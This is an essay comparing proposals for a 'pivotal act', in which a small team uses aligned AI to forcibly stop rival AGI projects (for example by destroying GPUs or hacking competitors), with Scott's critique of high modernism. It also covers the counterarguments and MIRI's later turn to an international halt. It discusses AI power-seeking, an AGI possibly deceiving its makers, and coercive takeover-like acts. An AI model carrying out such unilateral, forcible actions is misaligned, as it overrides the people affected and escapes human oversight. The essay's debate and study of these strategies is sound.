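# Pivotal acts by small AI teams, compared with the failed schemes of high modernism

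## What a pivotal act is and what high modernism is

In writing on AI safety, a pivotal act is an action, usually taken with the help of powerful AI, that decisively raises the chance that humanity survives the arrival of advanced AI. The idea comes from researchers around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. They argued that once a few projects know how to build AI far more capable than people, one of them will soon build a system that kills everyone, unless somebody first uses such an AI to prevent it. Their usual example is an AI that disables every GPU in the world, the type of chip used to train and run most large AI systems.

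High modernism is the political scientist James C. Scott's name, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), for the belief that experts can redesign society and nature from above on scientific principles. Scott asked why so many well-meant schemes of the twentieth century, including Soviet collectivisation, ended so badly. He explained the failures as much by who could resist the planners as by what the planners believed. He was writing about states and their subjects, but a handful of engineers who propose to change everyone's future in one stroke, relying on their own technical judgment and perhaps telling no one, bring his planners to mind.

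### Pivotal acts

The standard definition comes from *Pivotal act*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of building AI that reliably does what its operators intend). The entry reserves the term for actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". This time scale excludes nearly everything that happens this year, except whatever settles whether humanity has a future. The opposite of a pivotal act is an existential catastrophe, which makes an equally lasting difference for the worse. Researchers once used "pivotal" for both, but they needed a separate word for the good events. By late 2021 they reserved it for those that "upset the current gameboard", either by securing a good long-term outcome or by making one far more likely.

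Arbital calls "pivotal act" a guarded term, meaning one that people will want to stretch but should not. They are tempted to stretch it when they have lost the argument that a project is decisive and fall back on claiming that it is at least relevant. Suppose that engineers confine an AI they do not trust so tightly that it can only prove theorems chosen in advance, and that a machine checks each proof and then discards it. People would learn only that certain theorems are provable. A defender could say that the device advances mathematics and that mathematics helps with alignment. Both claims may be true, but the device would be one of a great many contributions to mathematics, and it would leave the danger from AI unchanged.

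The contrasting example is an AI that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the copies at 10,000 times human speed, giving each copy about 27 years of work per day. The copies might still fail to solve alignment, so the act does not save anyone by itself. It counts as pivotal because nobody would otherwise have such copies, and because having centuries to check their work puts researchers in a different position from being in a race.

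Arbital illustrates the threshold with a deck of cards. The aces are superintelligences, red for a good outcome and black for a fatal one, and cards are dealt until an ace turns up. An act that changes the remaining aces from 10 per cent red to 90 per cent red is pivotal. One that raises the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 per cent is "highly desirable, but not pivotal", and slowing the deal by 1 per cent is not pivotal either. The metaphor does not specify how large a gain must be, between one and eighty percentage points, for an act to be pivotal. The entry acknowledges this, saying that nobody would need to reason about kinds of act if there were solid numbers for each act's effect, but that such numbers are unlikely.

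By this standard, curing cancer, proving the Riemann hypothesis, and making a billion dollars on the stock market are not pivotal. A unified world government with strong monitoring of dangerous technologies is a borderline case, as is a gene therapy that brings everybody up to the equivalent of an IQ of 120.

The candidates that do qualify include uploading researchers, enhancing human intelligence so much that the best enhanced people are in a different class from the smartest unenhanced people, and building an AI that would "prevent the origin of all hostile superintelligences", in the nice case only temporarily and with acceptable collateral damage. Nanotechnology also qualifies if it provides a route to one of the others. Arbital does not sort these by whether they force anybody to do anything, but that distinction matters for a comparison with high modernism, because the charge of imposition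 fits only the preventive kind of act. A volunteer who takes an intelligence-enhancing treatment imposes nothing on the neighbours, but an AI that prevents all hostile superintelligences has to stop people who believe they are building something useful, wherever they live and whether or not they agree about the danger. The people who run the AI also decide how much damage is acceptable.

The gentler examples, however, may only postpone the coercion. If the uploaded researchers solve alignment, they will have a design for a safe AI, but other people could still build an unsafe one, and someone would have to persuade them not to or stop them.

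The term's meaning has drifted despite the effort to guard it. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a forum post, traces the term to Arbital in 2015 and its spread to a series of MIRI conversations published in 2021. Its author suspects that most people picked the term up from context, and complains that they now use it for anything that delays AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks) by a few years or decades. A reply to the post argues that a six-year delay can qualify, but only if there is a second plan that would secure a lasting good outcome provided humanity survives for six years after AGI arrives.

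Another commenter there would drop the term altogether because it pushes people to look for heroic actions. Engineers make a nuclear power station safe by intervening at many points and adding layers of defence, so that a failure in one place does not spread, rather than by one strong intervention. The commenter grants that a squad of armed police could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room in time, but says most of a plant's safety comes from other measures. On this view, searching for a pivotal act replaces a messy problem with a tidy one that is harder to solve. The reply in the thread is that these are rules of thumb about complex systems in general, and that someone who has met an exception can't tell so from the rules: "You just die if you over-rely on the heuristic." The reply is fair as far as it goes, because a rule about most complex systems cannot settle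 a case without precedent. But the lack of precedent also means there is no record of single decisive acts that worked.

### Task AGI and the acute risk period

A team that wanted to carry out a preventive act would need an AI that is strong enough for the job and aligned, meaning that it does what its operators intend even when it has the power to do otherwise. The usual proposal is Task AGI, which Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* defines as an AGI that follows a series of human orders, each limited enough in scope that the AI can complete it with bounded effort and gains nothing by continuing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a system a "genie", as opposed to a "sovereign", which pursues long-term goals in the world on its own judgment.

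There are several reasons to think a genie is easier to make safe than a sovereign. It can ask its users about an ambiguous order, if it notices the ambiguity. It needs no more power than its tasks require. Its makers also have less to explain to it. Curing cancer without killing the patients is hard to describe, but probably simpler to describe than everything people value. In *Limited AGI*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), a co-founder of MIRI, gives the principle as "don't run the search", as opposed to running a dangerous search and ensuring that it returns the right answer. He also lists obstacles. More power is useful for almost any goal, so the designers would have to block the AI's tendency to acquire it in many different places. An AI that lacks an ability in one field can also often work it out from more general abilities. Even a system with a bounded goal may not be bounded itself. Arbital's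 *Task (AI goal)* notes that a single subprocess that tries to improve memory efficiency as far as possible would spoil the design. On Arbital's account, building a genie instead of a sovereign should turn an "impossibly difficult" problem into an "insanely difficult" one.

A Task AGI has a political drawback. It is designed to take orders and make no large decisions of its own, so a few people make all of them. Those people are tempted to misuse it for as long as they control it, whereas the makers of a sovereign are tempted mainly while they are building it. Arbital names this continuing moral hazard as the obvious disadvantage of a Task AGI.

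Those people would use it to end the acute risk period. LessWrong's short wiki entry *acute risk period* applies the phrase to all of history in which civilisation could be destroyed, by nuclear war as well as by AI, until humanity has spread so far across the stars that no single act could destroy everyone. In the debate over pivotal acts, the phrase refers more narrowly to the time during which some project could build an AI that destroys humanity and nothing reliably prevents it. One act against rival AI projects could end the period only in this narrower sense.

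*Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, a post explaining a strategy statement that MIRI published in 2017, corrects two misreadings of the plan. MIRI was describing what it would be least surprised to see in a world where things go well, not proposing to build AGI itself. It also asked developers to over-engineer for safety as well as build "systems with the bare minimum of capabilities for ending the acute risk period", so the minimum applied only to capabilities. In the discussion below the post, a reply on MIRI's behalf repeats the conditions for an adequate project, which include strong operational security, closed research and a commitment to the common good. The reply defines that commitment as concern for people's welfare now and in the long run, together with enough moral humility to avoid the planner's common mistake of rushing into every idea that sounds good.

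### Legibility, métis and the four elements

Scott started with the smaller question of why states always seem to have been at odds with people who move around, such as nomads, pastoralists and runaway slaves. He came to see states' repeated efforts to settle them as attempts to make society legible, meaning simple enough for a central authority to see, count and manage. A premodern state knew very little about its subjects' wealth or land, or even who they were. Permanent surnames, standard weights and land registers changed that, and each replaced an intricate local custom with a uniform system.

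Scott illustrates legibility with beekeeping. In old straw hives, the combs followed patterns that varied from hive to hive, and taking the honey often meant destroying the colony. The modern hive confines the queen to the lower chambers and stores the honey above in removable frames, so the keeper can inspect the colony and take only as much honey as it can spare. Scott does not object to legibility itself, which made public health measures and poor relief possible as well as political surveillance. He worries that a simplified description of a society tends to reshape that society when powerful people use it. For example, a land register with the force of law does more than describe who holds what, because its categories become the only ones that count.

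Scott lists legibility as one of four elements behind large disasters, and says that "All four are necessary for a full-fledged disaster." The first, the administrative ordering of nature and society, makes them legible and supplies the capacity for large-scale social engineering. High-modernist ideology supplies the desire. He describes it as "a faith that borrowed, as it were, the legitimacy of science and technology", and he separates it from scientific practice because its believers were uncritical and too optimistic about what they could plan. An authoritarian state, willing and able to coerce people into the design, supplies the determination. A civil society too weak to resist supplies "the leveled social terrain on which to build". The book's third chapter, *Authoritarian High Modernism*, lists only three elements because it treats the ideology and the ambition to order society as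 one. The substance is the same, but the boundaries between the four elements are evidently not sharp.

The ideology alone did not worry Scott much. He thinks it could spur reform in parliamentary societies, where planners had to negotiate with organised citizens. *Authoritarian High Modernism* names three things that held planners back in liberal democracies: the belief in a private sphere that the state may not enter, the belief that an economy is too complex for officials to manage in detail, and, most important by far, representative institutions through which people could push back. It also locates the danger in the planners' claim to scientific authority. If the experts have the one correct answer, other people's objections must come from ignorance or self-interest, and the ideology "tends to devalue or banish politics". Confidence about the future then makes present sacrifices easier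 to justify. Wars, depressions and revolutions favour this kind of planning because they bring emergency powers. Scott concedes that there may be no alternative to planning when a single goal, such as winning a war, is urgent enough to override the rest. Advocates of a pivotal act believe they face such a goal.

Scott explains why the schemes failed, as well as why nobody stopped them. He attributes the failures to plans leaving out métis, practical skill that people gain by experience and can hardly write down. The word comes from the Greek for the cunning of Odysseus. Nobody learns to ride a bicycle from written instructions. In a work-to-rule strike, workers follow every regulation to the letter and production nearly halts, because it had always depended on improvisations that no regulation contained. A ship's captain who has crossed an ocean hands over to a local pilot at the harbour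 mouth, because the pilot knows that port's sandbars and currents. Métis suits situations that are similar but never identical, and it takes practice, so somebody must have been through something similar before.

Scott recommends small steps when nobody can foresee how the parts of a problem will interact. He borrows a description of Japanese engineers who control erosion by building a dam or two in a valley, waiting to see what the water does, and only then deciding on the next dam. A planner who works this way can be wrong many times without doing much harm.

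Scott criticises planning that shuts out local knowledge and overrides people's objections. He denies that he is arguing against the state or against all bureaucratic planning, and he rejects a free-market conclusion. Some readers have still taken the book for a general attack on planning. J. Bradford DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, placed it at the end of the Austrian school of economists' long struggle against central planning. Scott adds that large firms simplify and standardise as heavily as states do, though for firms this must be profitable, so his argument can also apply to an AI developer that is a company. But he also observes that high modernists, even capitalist ones, needed the state to carry out their plans. A team with a sufficiently powerful AI might not need the state to carry out its own.

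Scott's account does not settle whether secrecy, acting alone and technical confidence put pivotal acts in the class of schemes he described, so anyone making the comparison has to supply the links. Secrecy is not one of his four elements, but a public that has never heard of a plan is no more able to resist it than one exhausted by war. Acting alone removes the negotiation that, according to Scott, turned some grand plans into useful reforms. Technical confidence comes closest to one of the four, at least if it exceeds the evidence. However, a preventive act would ban one kind of machine and leave the rest of life unchanged, which is much less than his planners wanted. Scott also holds that all four elements are necessary, so a likeness in one or two would not be enough to extend his conclusion to pivotal acts.

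## The case for one decisive act by the first team with aligned AI

The argument for a pivotal act starts from the rivals of whoever gets there first. A team that builds an aligned AI has solved the problem only for itself, because other teams will soon have AI of the same power and any one of them could be careless with it. Yudkowsky gave the best-known version of this argument in *AGI Ruin*, an essay of June 2022. Its fourth to ninth points come down to five premises:

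1. The means of building AGI spread. GPUs are everywhere already, and researchers keep improving the algorithms and publishing them.
2. Two years after the leading project becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do so.
3. Restraint by the strongest projects only postpones the danger, unless progress in both hardware and software stops completely across the whole Earth.
4. Somebody therefore has to stop the remaining projects while only one or a few have AGI.
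5. Any AI strong enough to stop them is too strong to be safe merely because it can't do much.

It follows that the first team must align an AI capable of killing everyone, and then use it.

Yudkowsky puts the deadline at two years in one place and at six months, one year or three years in others, and he gives no calculation for any of these figures. The argument depends only on a growing number of projects that could each make a fatal mistake, not on an exact deadline. Suppose, for illustration, that six projects each have an independent 90 per cent chance of getting through each year safely. All six would get through one year about 53 per cent of the time and two years about 28 per cent of the time. Persuading the most responsible project to stop would barely change those odds.

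Building something weak and harmless would not help the first team either. Yudkowsky remarks that a sponge is also harmless, but owning one does not stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. He used that laboratory as his usual example because its leaders openly scorned talk of AGI safety.

The claim that no weak act would suffice matters most, because a safe, limited tool that stopped the other projects would remove most of the plan's danger. Yudkowsky reasons that if people could stop the other projects without AI, they could do it today, but they can't because their opponents are about as capable as they are. An AI that could stop those projects must therefore do things its makers could not have worked out themselves, and an AI that capable is not safe by default. He also doubts that the makers could leave out the dangerous abilities, since an AI that learns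 to drive red cars will also be able to drive blue ones. He compares the finished system to a nuclear core, which stays safe only while people actively maintain the features that prevent a meltdown.

He sets a low bar for success and would accept an AI that could carry out a pivotal task with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks nearly all the difficulty lies in getting the chance that everyone dies below near-certainty, and that a team that managed this could probably get the risk under 5 per cent with only slightly more effort. The low bar makes sense if the alternative is almost certain extinction, but someone who put the danger of leaving things alone at one in ten would have to reject any act with a risk close to 50 per cent. Much of the disagreement about pivotal acts is about how dangerous it is to leave things alone, though the two sides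 often argue about character instead.

### What "burn all GPUs" was for

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs", though he says he does not advocate it. Tiny machines would have to hunt down every GPU in an open and very complicated environment, which would make the AI needlessly hard to align. He expected every known pivotal act to stay outside the Overton window (the range of ideas considered respectable in public debate), so he chose one that he could honestly disown if somebody objected. He calls it a mild overestimate of the power needed for the real act. If it were not an overestimate, he adds, it would be the smallest sufficient act and therefore the correct one, and he could no longer disown it.

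The example also gives researchers a way to test proposals for making AI safe. They can ask how a proposal would help to align a system that could shut down all the GPUs in the world. Yudkowsky says many proposals fail this test, because either the system they describe is too weak for the job, or it is strong enough but the proposal no longer makes it easy to align.

Yudkowsky's disclaimer covers only the example of burning GPUs, however. He still supports acts of that kind, and the essay doesn't name the one he would prefer. Critics of the GPU example are attacking an illustration of scale, but the essay contains little else for them to examine. He later defended the phrase as a way to be frank that such acts are frightening, and said that rival proposals often sound gentler only because they are vague.

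Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, has proposed a milder pivotal act. The team would use its AGI to build fast computer emulations of its best thinkers. Thousands of copies would monitor AGI projects around the world and intervene locally before any became dangerous, without mass destruction of property. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum found this much more reasonable than burning GPUs, but argued that emulating a brain probably requires experiments on human brains, and that AI could become dangerous well before anyone had the results. The commenter also could not see how the emulations would find every project in time, or what they would do to stop one.

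### The intended sequence

In a strategy statement, MIRI (2017) had already described where such an act would fit, reasoning backwards from a good future to the work researchers could do at the time. In chronological order, the scenario begins with developers choosing kinds of AI that people can understand. MIRI expected most other kinds to take years of extra work to align after the fact. One project then gains a lead long enough to spend a substantial part of it on safety. Its engineers can account for all the computation that does AGI-level work in their system, much as security engineers can explain why a program has no unforeseen holes.

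That project builds an aligned AGI with only the capabilities it needs to automate a fairly small set of concrete tasks in science and engineering. These tasks produce a technology that ends the acute risk period. MIRI did not specify the technology, but said that several plausible ones existed.

The act is followed by a stable period in which people can improve their judgement and solve the alignment problem for AI that acts on its own. Humanity decides what it wants from the long-run future only after that. MIRI held that nobody could say much with confidence about what that future should be, and that rushing to lock in a vision of it would probably lead to catastrophic mistakes. Supporters therefore see the pivotal act as a way to avoid planning the future under pressure. MIRI was not writing about Scott, but a critic who calls the plan high modernist has to address this part of it. The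 plan also requires the period to stay stable, which is a separate question.

The team need not be small. MIRI thought AGI might come from anything between a Silicon Valley startup and a large multinational collaboration. It cared more about how the project was run than about its size. In 2017, it did not believe that any existing project met all its conditions. One condition was "trustworthy command", which a reply in the discussion of *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* explains to mean that everyone in the chain of command would understand how difficult and dangerous alignment is, and that non-technical leaders could not interfere if the technical leaders needed to delete the code or abandon the project.

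The case for a pivotal act depends on there being a period in which AI can be trusted with one enormous task but not with much else. A comment on the LessWrong post *AI regulation may be more important than AI alignment* traces the idea to a belief that AI will be able to carry out such an act long before anyone can trust it with runaway self-improvement and industrial expansion. If that trust came early, the commenter says, a civilisation that had grown rich and strong with AI could meet every attack with millions of defensive drones, and could enforce a ban on the most dangerous technologies if negotiations failed. It would not need one team to take sudden, decisive action.

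### Setting out to act, and acting if able

The blogger Scott Alexander accepted all of this but still thought that nobody should found a company to carry out a pivotal act. He said so in a comment on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), a post by the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch that argued against planning such acts. Bensinger quoted the comment in the later discussion of *AGI Ruin* and then went further.

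Alexander argues that a team that finds it could build an AI capable of destroying all competing projects has learned that AGI has arrived, that rivals are probably close behind, that AI abilities are growing fast, and that regulation has failed, because it did not stop this team. Using such an AI might then be the right decision, even if planning to do so ten years earlier would have been reckless. Alexander suggests a norm that good people who stumble into such a position should use it. He doubts that this would speed up the race, since people who want to seize power will act whatever the norm is, and good people should not mind which good team gets there first. He admits that "good" and "bad" are crude terms here. Rival teams will also disagree about which of them are good, and a team that distrusts its rivals has a reason to race them.

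Bensinger is more confident than Alexander that the first AGI systems will be powerful enough for a pivotal act, but not that anyone will know how to align them. He therefore wants AGI developers to consider a pivotal act much earlier and make it more central to their plans. He argues that ruling it out because it sounds extreme means giving up in advance on every future in which early AGI turns out to be very powerful. He points out that nuclear deterrence was also an extreme and novel strategy when nuclear weapons were new. He expects careful projects to be slower than careless ones, so each extra layer of approval makes a careful project more likely to cut corners or arrive too late.

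One complaint is that a team would be deciding for people who had no say. Bensinger replies that a fire brigade puts out the fire first and asks for everyone's views afterwards. He applies this only to preventing the near-term death of all humans, not to goals such as curing cancer. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because townspeople set up their fire brigade in advance, pay for it, and can dismiss its chief. A team planning a pivotal act would have no such mandate unless somebody gave it one.

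In practice, it is also hard to distinguish setting out to act from acting only if the chance arises. A team that gained the ability by accident would be unlikely to have the closed research, tight security and well-drilled chain of command that MIRI thought necessary. Those take years to build, and a team that had spent years building them would already have been planning to act.

### How the premises have fared by 2026

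By October 2026, no project had shown that it could destroy the world with an AI, so the central claims remain forecasts. Some of the supporting claims are easier to judge.

The claim that GPUs are everywhere looks overstated, at least for the hardware that matters most. MIRI's governance researchers now work on proposals for governments to track advanced AI chips, which would hardly be possible if there were too many to count. The claim that algorithms keep improving has held up better. The same researchers believe the limits they propose would be sufficient if governments adopted them immediately, but they concede that new methods of building AI could make those limits less effective. If the number of chips needed to build a dangerous system kept falling, it would eventually be too small for anyone to track.

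Nobody can yet test the figures of two years and five rivals, because the two years start only when one project becomes able to destroy the world. But several companies were evidently in the race. MIRI's December fundraising appeal (2025) described the leading laboratories as explicitly rushing to create superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

Yudkowsky's claim about restraint holds however well individual companies behave, because a developer that pauses for a month or a year delays its own systems but leaves its competitors free to continue. Only a halt that held everywhere would count against the claim, and none was in force in October 2026.

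The idea that a well-placed team would act in time has weaker support. Critch observed with relief in 2022 that successful AI laboratories did not seem to hold the pivotal-act philosophy. He was judging from the outside, and a laboratory that intended to shut down its competitors would have good reason to keep quiet about it. If he was right, the projects most likely to reach AGI first were not preparing to take the step the argument requires.

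The claim that no weak act would suffice still has support among people who otherwise disagree. Critch agrees with Yudkowsky about it but draws the opposite conclusion, that if any sufficient act is bound to be dangerous, no single institution should attempt one. Part of Yudkowsky's evidence is that nobody in his circle had named a safe and sufficient act. That is weak evidence, since few people had looked and most of them shared his assumptions.

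The hopes MIRI set out in 2017 have held up less well than Yudkowsky's premises. MIRI wanted developers to choose designs they could understand from the inside. By 2025 it was teaching the public that companies grow AI systems rather than craft them, meaning that engineers train a system without designing what goes on inside it. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, wrote that the institute's own push to find a better way, begun in 2017, had "largely failed".

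### MIRI's turn towards an international halt

In 2022 Bensinger listed three ways to keep AGI from spreading. Governments could use existing technology to impose a lasting worldwide ban, backed by pervasive monitoring. A project could use early AGI to stop the spread. Or someone could develop another technology first, such as brain emulation, and use that. The ban seemed impossible to him, but within about a year it had become MIRI's main policy aim.

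MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and had found the public and politicians more willing to listen than it had expected. *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) records that MIRI's senior staff had already come to think AGI was nearer than they had supposed, partly because AI research was becoming more exciting and better funded. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then impressed some of them more than they had expected, and in a late 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median forecast for AGI was nine years away. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, under an international agreement backed by real means of enforcement. MIRI made a halt its aim that year. If governments would not agree to one yet, it wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop AI development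 later. MIRI did not think the new policy was likely to work, but it thought the policy had a better chance than the other plans it knew of.

MIRI could make this change without abandoning the argument of *AGI Ruin*. Yudkowsky had always accepted that restraint would work if hardware and software progress stopped everywhere. In 2022 he considered this too unlikely to plan around, but MIRI now spends much of its effort trying to bring it about. The goal is still to end the acute risk period, but governments would do it instead of a team and its AI. Yudkowsky and Soares still want to use the time gained. They think people at their present level of ability should not attempt alignment at all, but should first find ways to enhance human intelligence and leave the problem to the smarter people who result.

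In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue to a general audience that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. This weakens the case for a decisive act, which assumes a team that has aligned AI. According to the book, even the most careful team will not have it using present methods. Someone who accepts the 2022 argument could answer that a later method might still produce such a team. But the team could not act until that method existed, whereas governments could start working on a halt immediately.

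The Decoder reported in *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn* that Yudkowsky told the *New York Times* he would count the book as a success if it helped bring about an effective international treaty shutting AI down. He called anything less "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death". In its appeal at the end of 2025, MIRI described a communications team of about seven people and a governance team that had published a draft treaty and then a draft international agreement. MIRI planned to turn these drafts into measures that politicians could take up directly, and it continued only a small amount of technical alignment research.

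MIRI's 2025 fundraiser was its first in six years. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*, individual donors gave about $1.8 million, and matching funds brought the total to $3.4 million, or 56 per cent of the $6 million target. MIRI had been unsure how much support to expect because its strategy had changed so much since its last fundraiser.

In 2025 a post on the EA Forum tried to revive the pivotal act, this time with attention to people and power structures, which MIRI had written little about earlier. In its account of trustworthy command, MIRI settled whether the engineers could overrule the managers, but not who would choose the engineers or whether anyone outside the project could overrule them.

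## The objection to secrecy and to acting alone

A team planning a pivotal act would hold the plan for years before it could use it, and critics argue that holding the plan would do harm even if the team never carried it out. Andrew Critch made this case in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* in April 2022, two months before *AGI Ruin* appeared. He was replying to people he had met, at least a dozen of whom had told him seriously that AGI companies ought to shut one another down by force. More had joked about it without making clear that they were joking.

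Critch asks readers to imagine an institution whose purpose is to find a way to use AGI to forcibly shut down every other AGI project, either by itself or through an ally it will choose later. He counts as force anything that violates, or threatens to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. The institution might hack into competitors' computers and destroy their data, or use tiny robots to wreck their hardware without hurting anybody. It might flood the media with machine-written campaigns until the law closed its competitors down. Or it might demonstrate one of these powers and then bargain. The objection therefore covers much more than burning GPUs, since the media campaign destroys no hardware and ends in a lawful closure.

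### Harm before the act

The trouble starts with hiring, because such a project needs people who will adopt, or at least tolerate, a hostile attitude to the rest of the world. Critch expects them to distrust neighbouring institutions and collaborate badly, and those institutions to withdraw their support in return. The feeling of "us against the world" weakens as the staff grows, because people no longer all know each other and some leave for other organisations. A recruit who voices an ordinary doubt then looks like someone who might defect from the plan. If the team gains control of a powerful technology, its members will feel pressure to use it before competitors can stop them or prepare a defence.

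A team that treats doubt as disloyalty will silence or drive away the people most likely to notice that its AI isn't ready. That would also undermine the trustworthy command that MIRI wanted.

Critch also expects the plan to make rival companies more desperate and more willing to take risks, which is the opposite of what the team wants. Staff move between companies and talk, so rivals will learn that the team is willing to break into their property. They will fear for their physical safety as well as their business, because an attack on hardware could accidentally hurt people nearby. They will also see that whoever wins keeps some control over the future and gets to try its own theory of how to make AI safe.

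Critch labels these claims as predictions, and he names no organisation that operated under such a plan and fell apart. Intelligence services recruit people for hostile work and keep their loyalty for decades, so hostility to outsiders does not by itself make an organisation unmanageable. But those services have a state's money and legal authority, and a private project would have neither. A commenter on the post doubted the claim about racing, because AI companies already had more than enough reasons to race and one more would hardly matter. That doubt is reasonable about speed, but it does not weaken the claim about fear, because commercial competition gives a company no reason to expect its rival to destroy its data centres.

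Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware quickly and widely, for example with non-nuclear devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse, and should keep them for emergencies, such as when an AGI has leaked onto the internet or an irresponsible country is building one unsafely. A weapon aimed at chips is much better in such a case than explosives or mass brainwashing. But he objects to AGI developers planning to build and use such weapons themselves. An AGI that carries out an attack, or even designs one, might be deceiving its makers. He also thinks developers have a better option, because they will produce surprising results before they reach AGI and can show them to influential outsiders, who can then help regulate the technology. He later developed this idea into what he calls a pivotal process.

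Critch's distinction therefore depends on who holds the power to shut AI down. Under his approach, the people holding that power would have a mandate that a private team lacks. Yudkowsky replied that getting humanity to build such a capability sounded impossible. Critch granted that, as a detached observer, he might bet on Yudkowsky's side, but he still thought it unproductive to give up on established institutions.

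Critch's first version called for "legitimate" global regulation. One commenter objected that the word blurs several different complaints, as if someone called a new COVID test illegitimate without saying whether it didn't work or merely lacked a regulator's approval. Critch called this his favourite feedback, and in the revised text he wrote about support from "a broader base of consensual actors" instead. The change makes it clearer that his objection is less about official approval than about whether many parties have agreed.

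### Wentworth's comparison

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, answered that a list of drawbacks proves little until someone compares it with the drawbacks of the alternative. An opponent of acting alone has to argue either that a unilateral act would be so bad that people should accept a much higher chance of extinction to avoid it, or that aiming for one would not reduce the chance of extinction much more than aiming for a joint act. Wentworth assumed that most opponents meant the latter, and he thought they were wrong. He thought getting all the major governments to act together was so hard that aiming to act alone raised the chance of success by several orders of magnitude, even after accounting for every drawback on Critch's list.

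Critch replied that Wentworth was still judging the act without the intentions that have to precede it. He said a team has to prepare for such an act, and the preparation causes fear and panic in other institutions. Wentworth said he understood this and had already taken it into account, but he thought Critch still had not made the comparison.

Neither Critch nor Wentworth gives numbers, but a simple calculation shows what they disagree about. Suppose a team acting alone has a 10 per cent chance of success, a joint effort has a 2 per cent chance, and either success means survival. If the attempt fails, humanity may still survive by luck or by other means. Someone might put that chance at 50 per cent and think the fear and racing caused by a unilateral plan would cut it to 30 per cent. On these estimates, the total chance of survival is 37 per cent from planning to act alone and 51 per cent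 from working for a joint act, so Critch is right even though acting alone is five times as likely to succeed. If someone instead puts the chance of surviving a failed attempt at 2 per cent, Wentworth is right, because the unilateral plan gives a total of 10 per cent even if it cuts that chance to zero, against about 4 per cent for the joint effort.

The dispute about intentions, like the case for the act, thus depends on how likely people are to survive if nobody does anything decisive. Wentworth was pessimistic about joint action partly because governments had failed to ban gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous. About a year later he wrote that he should probably lose some credit for that argument, because governments had moved slightly closer to stopping work on more capable AI, though he still expected no ban.

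Another participant pointed out that both men could be right in their criticisms: regulation might be close to hopeless, and so might building an organisation that can act alone without first making enemies of everybody. This commenter was uneasy that people kept finding everyone else's plan more impossible than their own. On the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, a commenter suggested treating the choice as a matter of degree. Somebody who could build a perfectly aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political skill, and a ruler who already controlled the world would need no technical skill. Everyone in between needs some of both, and the less they have of one, the more they need of the other. Critch preferred this to the either-or choice that people had been debating. It may also explain why unilateral plans attract small teams, whose strength is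 technical ability.

### The unilateralist's curse

Critch's argument would apply even if only one team had such a plan. A further problem arises if several teams could each act, even when all of them are honest and well-meaning. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a group of agents who each want to do something only if it serves the common good. Each agent judges the action's value separately and can go ahead whatever the others think, so the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about it.

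Suppose that an act is harmful, and that each of five independent teams has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging it as good. The chance that all five refrain is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 59 per cent, so the chance that at least one acts is about 41 per cent. With ten teams it is 65 per cent. To reduce the risk with five teams to 10 per cent, each team would have to cut its error rate to about 2 per cent.

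The general formula is P = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>, where N is the number of agents, p is the chance that any one of them wrongly judges the act to be good, and P is the chance that at least one does. Bostrom and colleagues derive p by assuming that each agent's estimate of the act's value is its true value, V*, plus an independent random error. If F(d) is the probability that an error is no larger than d, then a harmful act looks good to a given agent with probability p = 1 − F(−V*). With normally distributed errors and an act whose true harm equals one standard deviation of those errors, p is about 16 per cent. With four agents, the chance that at least one judges the act to be good is then about even, and if the act is only slightly harmful, at least one almost certainly will.

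Everyone in the model is unbiased and unselfish. Their errors are as likely to be too low as too high, so the average of all the estimates would be a good guide. But the highest estimate tends to be too high, and its error tends to increase with the size of the group. Economists call the same effect in auctions the winner's curse. If bidders independently estimate the value of an oil field, the winner has probably overestimated it.

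Among the paper's historical cases, the physicist Joseph Rotblat comes closest to a pivotal act. In 1939 he noticed that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it used, which meant that a chain reaction and an enormous explosion were possible. He decided to tell nobody, but when war broke out he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. According to the paper, this set off the British atomic project. He later left the Manhattan Project, having concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. He had acted for the common good on a mistaken estimate of how close a rival was, and a team planning a pivotal act would have to make the same kind of estimate. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to judge whether he was wrong to speak. They are more confident that Thomas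 Austin was wrong to import a dozen or two European rabbits into Australia for hunting in 1859.

The curse disappears if only one team is able to act, because N is then 1 and the chance of a harmful act is that team's own 10 per cent. With two teams it is 19 per cent. Yudkowsky wants the act to happen while only one project or a few have AGI, so N might well be small. The calculation also assumes that the teams err independently. If they share all their information and reason alike, they will be right or wrong together, and the danger stays near 10 per cent however many teams there are. Teams that have read the same essays and tested their AI by the same methods probably fall between full independence and full agreement.

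Bostrom and colleagues also assume that the act has the same value whoever carries it out. This fits the release of a virus better than a pivotal act, since one team's AI might be aligned and another's not. Each team would then be judging a different act, because it would be asking whether its own AI was safe. There would still be several independent chances of a fatal error, however, and the team that makes the error will be among the most confident. The formula also covers only harmful acts. If the act is good, having several teams able to carry it out provides insurance.

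Supporters of a pivotal act can use the same arithmetic, since their fear of one careless project among many is the unilateralist's curse applied to building AGI. The act would forcibly reduce N, the number of projects, to 1. This helps only if the team that carries it out is not itself the overconfident one.

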